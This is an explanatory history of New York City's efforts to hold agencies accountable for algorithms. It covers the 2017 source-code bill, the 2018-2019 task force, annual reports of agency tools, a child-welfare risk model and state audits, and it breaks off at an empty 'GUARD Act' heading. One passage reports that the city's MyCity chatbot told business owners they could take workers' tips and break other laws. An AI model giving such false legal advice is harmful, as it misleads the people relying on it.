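# The New York City Council Committee on Technology and algorithmic accountability

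## The committee and its 2017 bill to publish source code

The Committee on Technology of the New York City Council, the city's 51-member legislature, oversees how city government uses technology. Since 2017 much of its work has concerned how officials should answer for decisions they make with the help of software when neither the public nor the Council can see how that software works. The committee first considered a bill to make agencies publish source code, the human-readable text in which programmers write software, but dropped that requirement within four months. A task force, annual public lists of agency software, a review office and independent audits of hiring tools followed.

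### What the committee can and cannot do

The committee has five Council members, who hold public hearings, question agency officials and vote on the bills that the Council refers to them. Some of the hearings are oversight hearings, which can cover a subject even when there is no bill on it. Each bill has an "Int." number, short for Introduction, and an amended version adds a letter to it. A bill that the committee approves goes to the full Council. If the Council passes it, the mayor has 30 days to sign or veto it, and if the mayor does neither, it becomes a local law anyway, as Richardson explains in *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical history of the city's first algorithm law.

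The mayor runs the agencies, so the committee cannot order the police or the fire department to change or retire a program. It can ask about a program or propose a law, but for both it depends on information that the agencies hold. James Vacca, who chaired the committee in 2017, complained that a lack of basic knowledge "impeded" the Council's oversight (Powles, 2017, *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable*). The public could not readily find out how much the city spent on algorithmic services or how much of New Yorkers' data it shared with contractors.

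Term limits ended Vacca's tenure in December 2017. Peter Koo followed and was chair in 2019, Robert Holden took over around January 2020, and Jennifer Gutiérrez was chair from January 2022 until the end of 2025. When Gutiérrez started, the committee oversaw the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment, NYC TV, and the new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the mayoral agency responsible for city technology, as Gotham Gazette reported in *Speaker Adams Names City Council Leadership, New Committee Chairs and Members*. Carmen De La Rosa has been chair since January 2026.

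The committee shares the subject with others. The POST Act of 2020 required the police department to report publicly on its surveillance tools. In April 2025 the Council strengthened it with three bills, and Gutiérrez co-chaired the hearings on them, according to the New York City Council. Since 2021 another law has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues to post a sign if they collect customers' biometric identifiers, such as face scans. A bill to ban biometric recognition in places open to the public, Int. 213 of 2026, had not passed by early December, according to intro.nyc's *Carmen N. De La Rosa*. Council members have also proposed a bill on software landlords use to set rents. On November 12, 2026, the Council passed a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price a particular customer sees. Council Speaker Julie Menin sponsored the ban and rejected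 objections from companies including Uber, as Tissera reported in *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (2026).

### Automated decision systems

The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), the amended form of Vacca's bill, defines an automated decision system (ADS) as a computerized algorithm, with or without machine learning, that is used to make or help make decisions. An agency's system counts if it bears on rules, policies or actions that affect the public. New York's education department used algorithms to evaluate teachers, and its fire department used them to predict where fires might start. The medical examiner's crime lab had written its own program to interpret difficult DNA samples.

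The phrase "help make" is a problem because a great deal of office software helps someone decide something. Craig Campbell, a city data official, told the committee in 2017 that "if you use a computer program, you're using an algorithm." The dispute over which software should count continued after the bill.

The city had already tried to make agencies accountable through publication. The Open Data Law of 2012 required them to put every public data set online in machine-readable form by the end of 2018 and to publish annual compliance plans (Sunlight Foundation, *New York City commits to open data and open code*, 2017).

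### Int. 1696 as Vacca introduced it

Vacca's interest in formulas predated the current wave of AI. In the 1970s, city officials reportedly used a formula from the New York City-RAND Institute to justify closing fire stations in the Bronx as arson was spreading there. In the 1980s, as a district manager in the borough, Vacca asked for more police officers and encountered another formula. "To this day, I don't know what is the formula," he told City & State in *Secret Formulas* (2017). He also credited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants.

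Int. 1696, which Vacca introduced on August 24, 2017, would have added 71 words to the Open Data Law, by the count in Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*. It would have applied to any city agency that used an algorithm, or "any other method of automated processing system of data," for targeting services, imposing penalties on people, or policing. Because coverage depended on the system's purpose, the bill would have covered an old staffing formula running on a computer as well as a new machine-learning model.

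The bill would have required an agency with such a system to publish the system's source code on its website and to let any user "submit data into such system for self-testing" and receive the result. Vacca had complained about students who were assigned to their sixth-choice high school. The family of such a student could have entered the student's details, changed one of them, run the system again and compared the two results without reading the code. Agencies would have had four months from the bill's signing to comply.

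### The hearing of October 16, 2017

The committee's hearing on the bill drew so many people that it had to move to a larger room, which was also standing room only. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reported that nobody present disputed that transparency was a worthy goal, but they disagreed about how to achieve it.

Supporters had evidence that existing law was not enough. In *Testimony on Int. 1696, Relating to the Disclosure of Source Code*, Levinson-Waldman (2017) described how the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tried to learn about predictive policing, which uses statistics to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. The New York police expected to spend about $45 million on the technology over five years. The center filed a public-records request in July 2016, but the department released nothing and then denied an appeal. The department released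 documents only after the center sued that December, and they did not include the source code.

The New York Civil Liberties Union gave the committee a reason to want the source code. In Colorado, programmers had written more than 900 mistakes into the system that administered public benefits, and the state wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients and pregnant women. Such errors arise when someone translates a written policy into software, so an outsider might find them by comparing the policy with the code. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that the inventors of the New York medical examiner's DNA program acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error in one key input, and that the program could not allow for relatives who share DNA. Thousands of criminal cases had relied on the program. Its code stayed secret until a federal judge lifted a protective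 order in October 2017.

Companies objected that the bill would expose their trade secrets. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, called the original bill "unworkable" because it could force the publication of confidential code. Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for Mayor Bill de Blasio, later told Powles that publication would breach the city's contracts and deter other vendors. In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Hidalgo (2017) replied on behalf of the civic technology group BetaNYC that trade secrets should never stand in the way of accountable government. That principle is attractive, but it doesn't address contracts the city has already signed. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argued more practically that New York can bargain for openness because it is the biggest customer many of these vendors will ever have. Frank Pasquale,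 a law professor at the University of Maryland, agreed about future contracts but conceded that past ones are hard to revisit. The city had a fair point about software it was already using, since the bill gave agencies only four months.

Officials were also worried about security. Don Sunderland, of the city's information technology department, warned that published code would give bad actors a roadmap, according to *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17*, informal notes that abehmiel took in the audience and cautions may contain errors. Programmers answered that secrecy is a poor defense. The code for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is public, and open review helps people find and repair flaws. It is uncertain how far this applies to city software, because an old benefits program might attract attackers long before it attracted the many expert readers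 that a popular open project has. As a partial solution, a Google employee who spoke as a private citizen suggested that the city could build new programs to be open from the start, since the objections concerned existing ones.

Another objection was that people could game the algorithms. The police department argued that criminals who had the code could learn where officers would patrol. Levinson-Waldman thought the risk remote, because such programs generally pick out small areas where officers spend part of a shift and do not reveal where each officer is. This is a good reply about patrols, but it works less well for benefits fraud, which the city also used algorithms to detect. Someone who knows which patterns trigger an investigation can avoid them, and the self-testing clause would have let a cheat test a false claim before filing it.

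The hardest question was whether source code explains a decision. City officials said that code was a small part of decision-making and that algorithms mostly supplemented human judgment. Rashida Richardson, then the NYCLU's legislative counsel and later the editor of *Confronting Black Boxes*, doubted that people would exercise much judgment, since a civil servant may "just rely on what the system shoots out." People who wanted transparency also had doubts about code. Kagan downloaded 277 megabytes of source code that the maker of Linksys routers had published after a lawsuit, but he understood the router no better afterward. A 60-page review by a master's student made the DNA program's code intelligible.

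The code alone may also leave out whatever produced the bias if a system learns from examples. One witness pointed out that the same algorithm can give different results after training on different data. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified at the hearing, later said that transparency "is not synonymous with releasing the source code."

Witnesses suggested several changes to the bill. Hidalgo wanted a central catalog listing each algorithm's purpose, data sources and a contact person, much as the Open Data Law did for data sets. Researchers from Cornell Tech proposed disclosing less than the full code and more about the data behind it. Goodman, who had helped prepare expert testimony, favored independent audits for bias and said that "the source code does not need to be disclosed," according to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*.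 The self-testing clause was a partial alternative to disclosing code, because it would have shown people results instead. But the Cornell Tech group noted that testing a closed system usually takes thousands of queries, far more than one family would run.

### From disclosure to a task force

Vacca first tried a compromise. A draft from that fall would have required the mayor to list every automated decision system in use and its purpose publicly. The mayor could either set out a plan for releasing technical information or explain in writing what prevented its release. The draft would also have created a task force to study the subject. Powles reported that the administration rejected this version as well.

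On December 7, 2017, the committee amended the bill again, leaving only its provision for a task force. Under Int. 1696-A, the task force would recommend, among other things, how the public could "meaningfully assess" agency systems, with technical information made public "where appropriate." The bill did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information. The committee approved it the same day, the Council passed it 47 to 0 on December 11, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature. Vacca took the change calmly, telling Government Technology, "I knew my bill was ambitious."

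Losing the list probably did more damage than losing the source code. Even the bill's supporters doubted that most people would learn much from published code. A list of systems and their purposes would have given the Council the basic facts it lacked without revealing any code. The task force now had to study the city's algorithms using only what the agencies chose to share.

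## The Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2018 to 2019

### What Local Law 49 required

Local Law 49 required the mayor, or someone the mayor designated, to convene the task force within 120 days and to choose its members and chair. The Council appointed none of them. The members had to include experts on the fairness, accountability and transparency of automated decision systems, and people from charities that represent New Yorkers affected by the systems. The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, so it excluded the offices of separately elected officials, such as the district attorneys.

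The New York City Council asked the task force for recommendations on six matters:

- criteria for deciding which agency systems its other proposals should cover
- a procedure for giving people an explanation of a decision that affected them, if an agency made it with the help of an ADS
- a procedure for finding out whether a system disproportionately affects people because of their race, age, gender, disability, citizenship status or another listed characteristic
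- a procedure for dealing with cases in which such a system harms someone
- a process for publishing enough about each system for the public to assess how it works and how the city uses it
- the feasibility of archiving the systems and their data.

The task force had 18 months from its creation to send a report to the mayor and the Council speaker. The mayor then had 10 days to publish the report, and the task force would dissolve 60 days after submitting it.

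No agency had to follow the recommendations. The law also did not require anyone to disclose information if doing so would break another law, interfere with law enforcement, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. On the same grounds, the mayor or the chair could limit who took part in a meeting.

The law's biggest weakness was that it didn't require agencies to tell the task force which automated decision systems they had, answer its questions or show it anything, even though it called for a process that would cover all of those systems. It also provided no budget or staff, so the members relied on the mayor's office for both. A mayor could have run a thorough inquiry under this law, but could also have complied by just appointing some experts and publishing whatever they wrote.

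### The members and the first year

De Blasio announced the chairs and the outside members on May 16, 2018, five days after the deadline. Vacca and a coalition of advocates and researchers had each sent him suggestions, and he appointed several people from the coalition's list, according to Richardson. The membership changed a little over the next 18 months. The *New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force Report* (2019) records that by the end the task force had three chairs, all city officials, and 17 members, six from city agencies and 11 from outside government. All of them volunteered while holding other jobs.

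The outsiders included Stoyanovich, the computer scientist who had testified on Vacca's bill, and Solon Barocas, who studied fairness in machine learning at Cornell and Microsoft. They also included Meredith Whittaker, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a New York University research center that studies the social effects of AI, and Julie Samuels, who ran the trade group Tech:NYC.

The coalition had asked the mayor to leave the police department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the medical examiner off the task force, because lawsuits or public criticism over their own systems could give them a conflict of interest. The first two got seats anyway. One reason to include them was that their officials knew what software they used and could have described it to the other members.

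The members began by trying to define an automated decision system (ADS) and were still trying nearly a year later. The law's definition is so broad that it arguably covers a clerk using a spreadsheet formula to add up figures. Some members thought such a broad definition would distract the city from the systems that had worried the Council and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. Others feared that a narrower definition would leave out important systems.

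Whittaker argued that a system's purpose and context should decide whether it counts as an automated decision system, so a spreadsheet could qualify. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation* gives the example of an Excel formula that weighs factors to determine someone's eligibility for benefits. That formula could do more harm than a sophisticated model that schedules street repairs, so Whittaker was right that the type of software is a poor guide. But applying a definition based on purpose requires knowing what each agency does with its software, and the task force did not have that information.

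In August 2018 the coalition sent the task force a proposed definition, detailed recommendations and a list of more than 127 experts and organizations to consult. The chairs thanked the coalition but never followed up, which Richardson calls a "key missed opportunity."

The public learned even less. The task force's website went up in November 2018 with a description of the project, an email address and a comment form, but it did not list all the members until February 2019. On March 1, the coalition wrote again asking for an "inclusive and meaningful public engagement process," in a letter AI Now published as *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019). Later that month, the city comptroller asked the chairs about eight types of system agencies were using, and the task force announced two public forums.

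### The oversight hearing of April 4, 2019

Koo's committee called in the task force's chairs for an update. Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, had become its chair. He appeared with his co-chairs, Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer, and Brittny Saunders, a deputy commissioner at the Commission on Human Rights.

Thamkittikasem told the committee the task force was still working on the definition, which had taken "more time than we originally thought that it would take." He said it was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city." The chairs also admitted that the task force had not reviewed any New York City systems. Thamkittikasem cited privacy and security concerns about examining them, and said his office would draft the final report. City & State New York's *Automated Decision Systems under study* (2019) reported that the chairs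 gave "few details about progress made" and that their vague answers frustrated advocates.

Two members of the task force then testified against how the city was running it. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) wrote, "To date, the City has not identified even a single system." Members had asked for examples many times. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two, but it gave no date.

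Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that privacy and security mattered, but argued that nobody could weigh those concerns against openness without basic details of a real system and the particular risk in disclosing it. They also said that work had been going well on "ADS Cards," forms the members had designed to collect specific details about a system from its developers and operators. The cards built on academic research into documenting data sets and models. At the start of 2019 the city had the task force abandon them, for reasons that Stoyanovich and Barocas said were still unclear to them.

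They asked the Council to press the city for enough information and examples to support concrete recommendations. If the city refused, they wanted the Council to amend Local Law 49 to give members legal authority to request this material. They also asked the Council to extend the deadline if necessary and oversee the work more actively.

Other witnesses had similar complaints. Haven and Selbst (2019), in *Open Algorithms Law*, testified for the research institute Data & Society that members needed details of the systems specific agencies used. Hidalgo (2019), in *Re: Oversight hearing of Local Law 49 of 2018*, pointed out that the task force had published no timeline, meeting notes or account of how it would reach its recommendations, and asked how the public could trust the result.

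Council members asked about the lack of public engagement and whether anyone other than task force members attended the meetings. Thamkittikasem answered that his office provided staff support. But Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate who had sat in for one of the members during 2018, said that an outside foundation had "effectively" driven the process for much of the first year and had been writing a first draft of the report until members complained.

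Koo followed up on April 26 with a six-page letter, which appears in AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). The letter had 13 numbered sets of questions. Koo asked whether the chairs would provide a list of systems voluntarily, since the law did not forbid it, and how accurate their recommendations could be without examples. Koo also asked how far the task force had considered examining the systems used by the six agencies that had officials on it. On privacy, Koo asked whether the city could remove personal details with the methods that Jin's office already applied to data. Other questions were whether task force members would write any of the report, whether the city could publish it if most of them disapproved, and whether it would include dissents.

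These were good questions, but a letter could not force the city to act on them. The committee chose to keep asking questions, although it had the power to propose the amendment that Stoyanovich and Barocas wanted.

### What the city supplied and what the public asked for

A week after the hearing, AI Now published its own list of systems in use in New York, compiled from news reports and public documents. The list covered child welfare, policing, education, fire, housing, benefits and public health. It was incomplete, but it showed that a useful inventory could be made without a perfect definition.

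By May 30, two agencies had presented tools to the task force. It eventually reviewed four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after city staff had worked out a procedure for legal review. The final report does not identify these systems or describe what members learned from them.

The task force held its two public forums at New York Law School, one on fairness and accountability on April 30 and one on transparency on May 30. Invited experts spoke for most of each evening, and only task force members could question them. The chairs ended the public portion of the first forum half an hour early, after audience members asked why they had so little information.

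At the second forum, Thamkittikasem presented a new checklist for deciding whether a tool counts as an ADS and said that the whole task force had reviewed it. Other members then told the audience that they had not agreed on its contents. Chancey Fleet, a librarian and disability advocate, had spent years on accessibility committees that had a mandate but no access to the products they were supposed to assess, and recognized the members' position. Fleet urged them to keep asking and to "make a granular record of answers and silences," according to the task force's transcript, *Public Engagement Forum* (2019).

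Fleet also described risks to disabled people. A traffic system might mistake a wheelchair for a bicycle because it has wheels, and a system designed to detect threatening behavior might flag a blind person's shifting gaze. A school-matching algorithm can weigh most preferences against each other, but a student who uses a wheelchair needs a wheelchair-accessible building.

In written comments to the task force, AI Now asked for the education department to release the choices that students entered into the school-matching system and the resulting matches. The department already published enrollment figures by race, but those cannot show whether a group is missing from a school because few of its members applied or because the system placed them elsewhere. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, wrote that the city should presume police data to be biased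 if it came from unlawful or discriminatory practices. The police would then have to prove that a system built on the data was fair. The fund also suggested that the city consider suspending every ADS until the task force had finished. That went too far, given that the law's definition might cover spreadsheets, but the task force could have debated the narrower proposal on police data.

Over the summer the task force held smaller community sessions in all five boroughs. One was with tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, whose landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrance. Richardson reports that the task force did not advertise the sessions on its website and that few people came to the one in Queens. The organizers found that people engaged most when the discussion started with a policy area relevant to their lives, which is another reason the lack of real examples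 was a problem.

### The report of November 2019

The mayor released the report on November 19, 2019. It contains 27 recommendations, many of which depend on a new central office that the report calls an "Organizational Structure." This office would advise agencies, write citywide guidelines and train staff. It would also explain automated systems to the public in plain language and run an online portal where people could ask about decisions.

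The task force left the definition unsettled and proposed instead that the new office rank systems by priority. The office would consider whether a system uses machine learning or personal information, how easily it can be explained, and how serious and lasting its effects could be. Agencies would report certain information about their highest-priority systems to the office, which would publish it after legal and security review. Agencies would also test systems for bias by comparing outcomes and error rates across groups. If a test found an unjustified disparity, officials would meet to draw up an action plan.

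This was a sensible outline, and the ranking was a practical answer to the spreadsheet problem. But the report left most of the law's questions to an office that did not yet exist. The Council had asked for criteria, and the report lists considerations for the office to use in developing them. The Council had also asked for a way to get an explanation of a decision, and the report mainly suggests adding information about ADS to the agencies' existing channels for complaints and inquiries. It contains little on archiving beyond keeping documentation and old versions of published information, and it lists the subject as unresolved.

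The report is so general because the task force included only what it could reach consensus on. Some members wanted the new office to have enforcement powers, and some wanted agencies to publish a detailed set of facts about each system, including the reasons for using it, but others disagreed. The report describes these disputes without saying who took which side or how many did.

The administration considered the project a success. According to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms*, the mayor's office said that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had reached consensus. It also said that de Blasio had acted on their main recommendation by creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. Laura Feyer, a city spokesperson, told MuckRock that the recommendations were "key" and "actionable."

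Stoyanovich, who had been very critical in April, called the report "significant progress." She still thought the city should have given members access to systems from the start, but she said the aim had been to advise the city, not to change policy immediately. She particularly valued the proposals on public education. Her support is better evidence of the report's value than praise from the mayor's office, because she had publicly opposed how the city ran the process.

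Whittaker disagreed, complaining that the report reflected the city's view and left out much of the dissent. She told WNYC that it could have been written without a task force, as *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms* (2019) reports. Her criticism has some merit, since a few officials could have written most of the recommendations from general knowledge of public administration, and little in them depends on having examined a New York system.

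### The shadow report

On December 4, 2019, AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, which Richardson edited with contributions from civil liberties groups and researchers. They wrote it before the city's report came out, so it is an alternative to that report and not a review of it. Many of the contributors had spent two years lobbying the task force, and Whittaker was among those who endorsed the paper, so it is also an account by participants. Its history of the process is critical throughout, but its central complaint, the lack of information, matches what the chairs themselves told the committee in April.

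The proposals are much more specific than the city's. Agencies would keep a public archive of the systems the rules cover and those they exclude, with reasons, and anyone could challenge an exclusion. Anyone who asked for an explanation of an automated decision would get one within 20 days, or within five business days if the decision concerned something critical such as benefits. Vendors would have to document their data and hand over any tests for bias. If a system caused harm, the agency would have to stop using it immediately if there was a comparable manual process. Otherwise, the agency would have to redesign the system with people from the affected communities.

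The shadow report also revived Vacca's original idea. It called for agencies to publish all their source code with plain-language explanations and to send printed copies to public libraries, according to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019). The proposal does not address much of the 2017 testimony about how little most people learn from code, although the explanations would help.

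Some other details also needed work. The shadow report offers a sample test under which an agency would have to justify a system that affects a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more." The usual four-fifths rule in American employment law flags a group whose selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Read literally, the report's version would catch only enormous gaps. Still, an agency could have started work on most of the report's proposals immediately. Richardson told PoliticsNY that many required no new legislation.

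### Why the task force achieved so little

Local Law 49 was partly to blame. It gave members no power to demand records, so they spent a year asking for them, and officials could ignore the task force's advice because it was not binding. But the law did not stop the city from describing its systems. Its exceptions protected particular kinds of sensitive information, not the name and purpose of every program. It also allowed the chair to restrict meetings that dealt with confidential material, which suggests that the Council expected the task force to see some.

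The broad definition is a weaker excuse. It made a complete inventory difficult, but the members did not have to classify every spreadsheet before looking at school matching or predictive policing, which are automated decision systems under any reasonable definition. Their first job under the law was also to choose which systems mattered.

Disagreement among the members explains the report better than it explains the process. Twenty people with very different jobs were unlikely to agree on enforcement powers, and the task force dropped the most specific ideas as it sought consensus. It could have published competing proposals for the Council to choose between. But the outside members' most basic request was for examples, which the city could have provided without any agreement on policy.

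The administration's conduct seems to have mattered most. The city withheld examples for almost a year, dropped the ADS Cards and kept the drafting in the mayor's office, all of which the weak law made possible. It cleared four examples once the Council and the press were paying attention, so it could probably have cleared some of them in 2018, even though legal review takes time and the city's worries about privacy and contracts may have been sincere.

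The task force was supposed to guide other governments, but by the end experts were warning of a "dangerous precedent," according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). State senator Andrew Gounardes had already copied the format in June 2019 with a bill for a task force on AI in New York State government. The coalition advised him on how to avoid the city's mistakes.

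## Reporting and review of the AI that city agencies use

### The algorithms officer, 2019 to 2022

On November 19, 2019, the day he released the task force's report, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019) gave the officer ten duties, including writing citywide policies, helping agencies rank their tools by risk, and collecting agencies' reports on the tools they used. The officer also had to run a public website about the tools and set up procedures for answering people affected by a tool and for investigating complaints of harm.

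The order was stronger than Local Law 49 in some ways. It required agencies to cooperate fully, and it let the Council speaker appoint three of the seven members of an advisory committee. But it gave the officer no power to stop an agency from using a harmful tool. The officer was supposed to report to the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, but Thamkittikasem held both posts when the first list of tools came out.

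That list, the NYC Mayor's Office of Operations' *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*, describes 16 tools that nine agencies were using in 2020. It covers only high-priority tools, meaning those that used AI or machine learning or handled personal information. Still, it was close to what Vacca had wanted in 2017. Thamkittikasem had told the committee in 2019 that the task force would not produce a list of algorithms, yet the officer's staff collected the reports in only about four months.

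One entry explains school matching, which Vacca had complained about. Each student first applies to their top choice. A school program holds seats provisionally and can later give an applicant's seat to someone who ranks higher, for example because of a better lottery number. Anyone it rejects moves on to the next choice on their list, and the process ends when every student has a match or has run out of choices. A parent can learn from this how a child might end up at a sixth choice, but can't check whether the software applied the steps correctly to that child, something Vacca's self-testing clause might have revealed.

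The City of New York listed 21 tools in a second directory, for 2021. Then Eric Adams became mayor, and on January 19, 2022, he abolished the officer's post and revoked de Blasio's order. *Executive Order 3* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2022) gave OTI the general job of guiding agencies and educating the public about algorithmic tools. It did not mention the complaint procedure, the advisory committee or the progress reports that de Blasio's order had required every two years. Adams could cancel all of these by executive order because de Blasio had created them by executive order.

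### What Local Law 35 requires

The annual list survived because the Council had just made it a legal requirement. The Council passed Local Law 35 on December 15, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned on January 14, 2022, five days before Adams's order. By December 31 each year, every agency must report the algorithmic tools it used in the prior year, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. For each tool, the agency gives the name, purpose, date it started using the tool, types and sources of data, and any vendor's role.

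The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022) does not require an agency to disclose information if doing so would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

OTI, which manages the process, lists a tool only if it meets three conditions. The tool must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis. It must make or help make decisions about policies and how to carry them out. Those decisions must also materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

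The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), which covers 2025, applies the test to hypothetical cases. A chatbot that answers residents' questions counts. A risk score that decides who gets a service also counts if the agency used machine learning to choose the score's inputs. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down does not count, because the office sees no material effect on the public. An online form that applies eligibility rules from state law to benefit applicants does not count either, because fixed rules are not data analysis.

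The test solves the spreadsheet problem that occupied the task force for so long, but it excludes some software that can do serious harm. A benefits system that applies fixed rules, like the faulty one in Colorado that the NYCLU warned about, could probably stay off the list no matter how many people it affected.

OTI's 2025 form covers 18 items. After four public sessions at Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people, OTI added questions about how often an agency uses a tool and how much the tool does without an employee's approval. The form has no questions about how accurate the tool is, whether anyone has tested it for bias, or what it costs.

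### From 31 tools to 86

New York is one of only a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The totals under Local Law 35 have risen every year:

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Some of this growth reflects new use. In 2025 OTI started using software that watches live camera feeds and sends an alert when, for example, a person enters a restricted area. The city's 311 app for complaints and service requests gained a feature that suggests a complaint category from a photo.

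But OTI has also been asking more offices to report. It testified that it worked with 45 agencies in 2023 and later asked 24 more offices, including the Council itself, to take part (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024). For 2025, 58 agencies took part. One newcomer, the city comptroller's office, reported two tools. One was a captioning program for social media videos that it started using in January 2025. The other was Google Translate, which had been on its website since 2014, so reporting it raised the total without any change in what the office was doing.

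The total is also a poor measure of how much software affects New Yorkers, because every entry counts equally. One entry covers automatic captions for 45 online events about open data, and another covers a single use of Anthropic's Claude to draft a list of city agencies. The total also includes the jail system's tools and the police department's three tools.

Thirty-nine of the 58 agencies reported no tools for 2025. Some may have none, but agencies decide what to report, and Council members have doubted the results. At a hearing on October 28, 2024, Gutiérrez asked OTI what agencies meant when they answered "NA." She also asked why the police department's entries on face recognition differed from what the public knew, and why the State Comptroller's auditors had found education department tools that did not match the department's reports. citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024)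 summarizes these exchanges.

### The model that flags families

Since May 2018, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, has used a model to select investigations for extra review. Its quality assurance unit can review only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation gets the score of the child at highest risk, and the unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores.

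The unit checks whether caseworkers have completed the required work and documentation. If it finds gaps, it contacts the field office and follows up. ACS does not show the scores to reviewers or investigators, and it states that the model helps choose cases for this review but does not support decisions about services for a family.

The public entry is fairly detailed. ACS built the model itself and trained it on 815,284 observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. It held back another 205,241 for testing. The inputs come only from the agency's own records, such as past investigations and time in foster care. In 2025 ACS retrained the model and extended it to CARES, a separate track that handles a growing share of child protection cases.

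ACS does not publish the test results, though. The entry gives no error rate, no comparison by race or income, and no full list of the variables. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* reports that critics have objected to the model's use of variables such as neighborhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status. The agency's statement that it uses only its own records doesn't answer this objection, because those records can contain the same information. Another problem is that the model learns to predict which allegations the agency will substantiate, and an agency that watches poor families more closely is likely to substantiate more allegations against them.

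The agency's best defense is that it uses the score for very little. A review that catches a caseworker's mistake could help a family as easily as hurt one. Hiding the scores from reviewers protects families less than it seems to, because reviewers who know how ACS selects cases also know that the model rated those families high-risk. A parent would most want to know whether the reviews lead to more children being removed from their homes or prevent serious abuse, but the entry contains no evidence on either.

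ACS has since used similar predictions more directly in decisions about families. Since February 2025, senior staff have used another model to decide which families in prevention services should have an ACS specialist at their planning meeting. A third model helps identify families who might receive one of 100 housing vouchers, although a service provider assesses each family's needs before offering one.

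### The State Comptroller's audits and the AI Action Plan

State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office audited how the city governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors looked at a sample of agencies that included ACS and the police, education and buildings departments. In 2023 they reported "incomplete and ad hoc approaches."

That October, Adams published the *NYC AI Action Plan*, which set 37 goals for guidance, training and reporting. OTI made progress on many of them, appointing an advisory network of outside experts, convening a steering committee of agencies and publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. The second-year *AI Action Plan Progress Report* lists new teaching material for city staff and research on buying AI systems.

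Agencies did not have to follow the plan's principles. At the 2024 hearing, Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard, OTI's executive director of research and collaboration, what would happen to an agency that ignored them. Foard could not point to a specific penalty and said the plan covered too many kinds of activity for one enforcement mechanism. He also told the committee that OTI had started or finished 31 of the plan's 37 actions. A year later, a spokesperson said OTI had "addressed" 35 but did not make clear how many it had finished.

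DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on August 27, 2026, and found that the city had only partly carried out each of the office's three recommendations. The auditors credited the city with defining AI, issuing the preliminary guidance and starting a process for assessing risk, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). But the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for handling the public's concerns. De Blasio had ordered an official to create such a process almost seven years earlier.

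OTI spokesperson Ray Legendre responded that the latest Local Law 35 report listed a record number of tools. That is an improvement, but it does not address the auditors' objection that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. Many of the new risk assessments were also voluntary.

### The MyCity chatbot

In September 2023 the city launched a chatbot to answer questions about running a business in New York. The following March, journalists at The Markup found that it was telling business owners they could do illegal things, including taking a cut of their workers' tips. THE CITY, a local news site, reported in April that the chatbot was still online and giving false information.

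At the committee's October 2024 hearing, Council Member Erik Bottcher asked Foard how accurate the chatbot was and how OTI had tested it. OTI kept the chatbot running and expanded it in 2025 to cover other city services. The city shut it down in February 2026, soon after Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor.

The chatbot's entry in the 2025 list names the vendors, Microsoft and EY, and the OpenAI model behind it. It classifies the tool as "fully autonomous" because no employee checked the answers before people saw them. The entry mentions the shutdown but not the wrong advice. Including the wrong advice would still have been too late for the business owners who used the chatbot in its first months, because agencies report tools only after they start using them.

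### The GUARD Act

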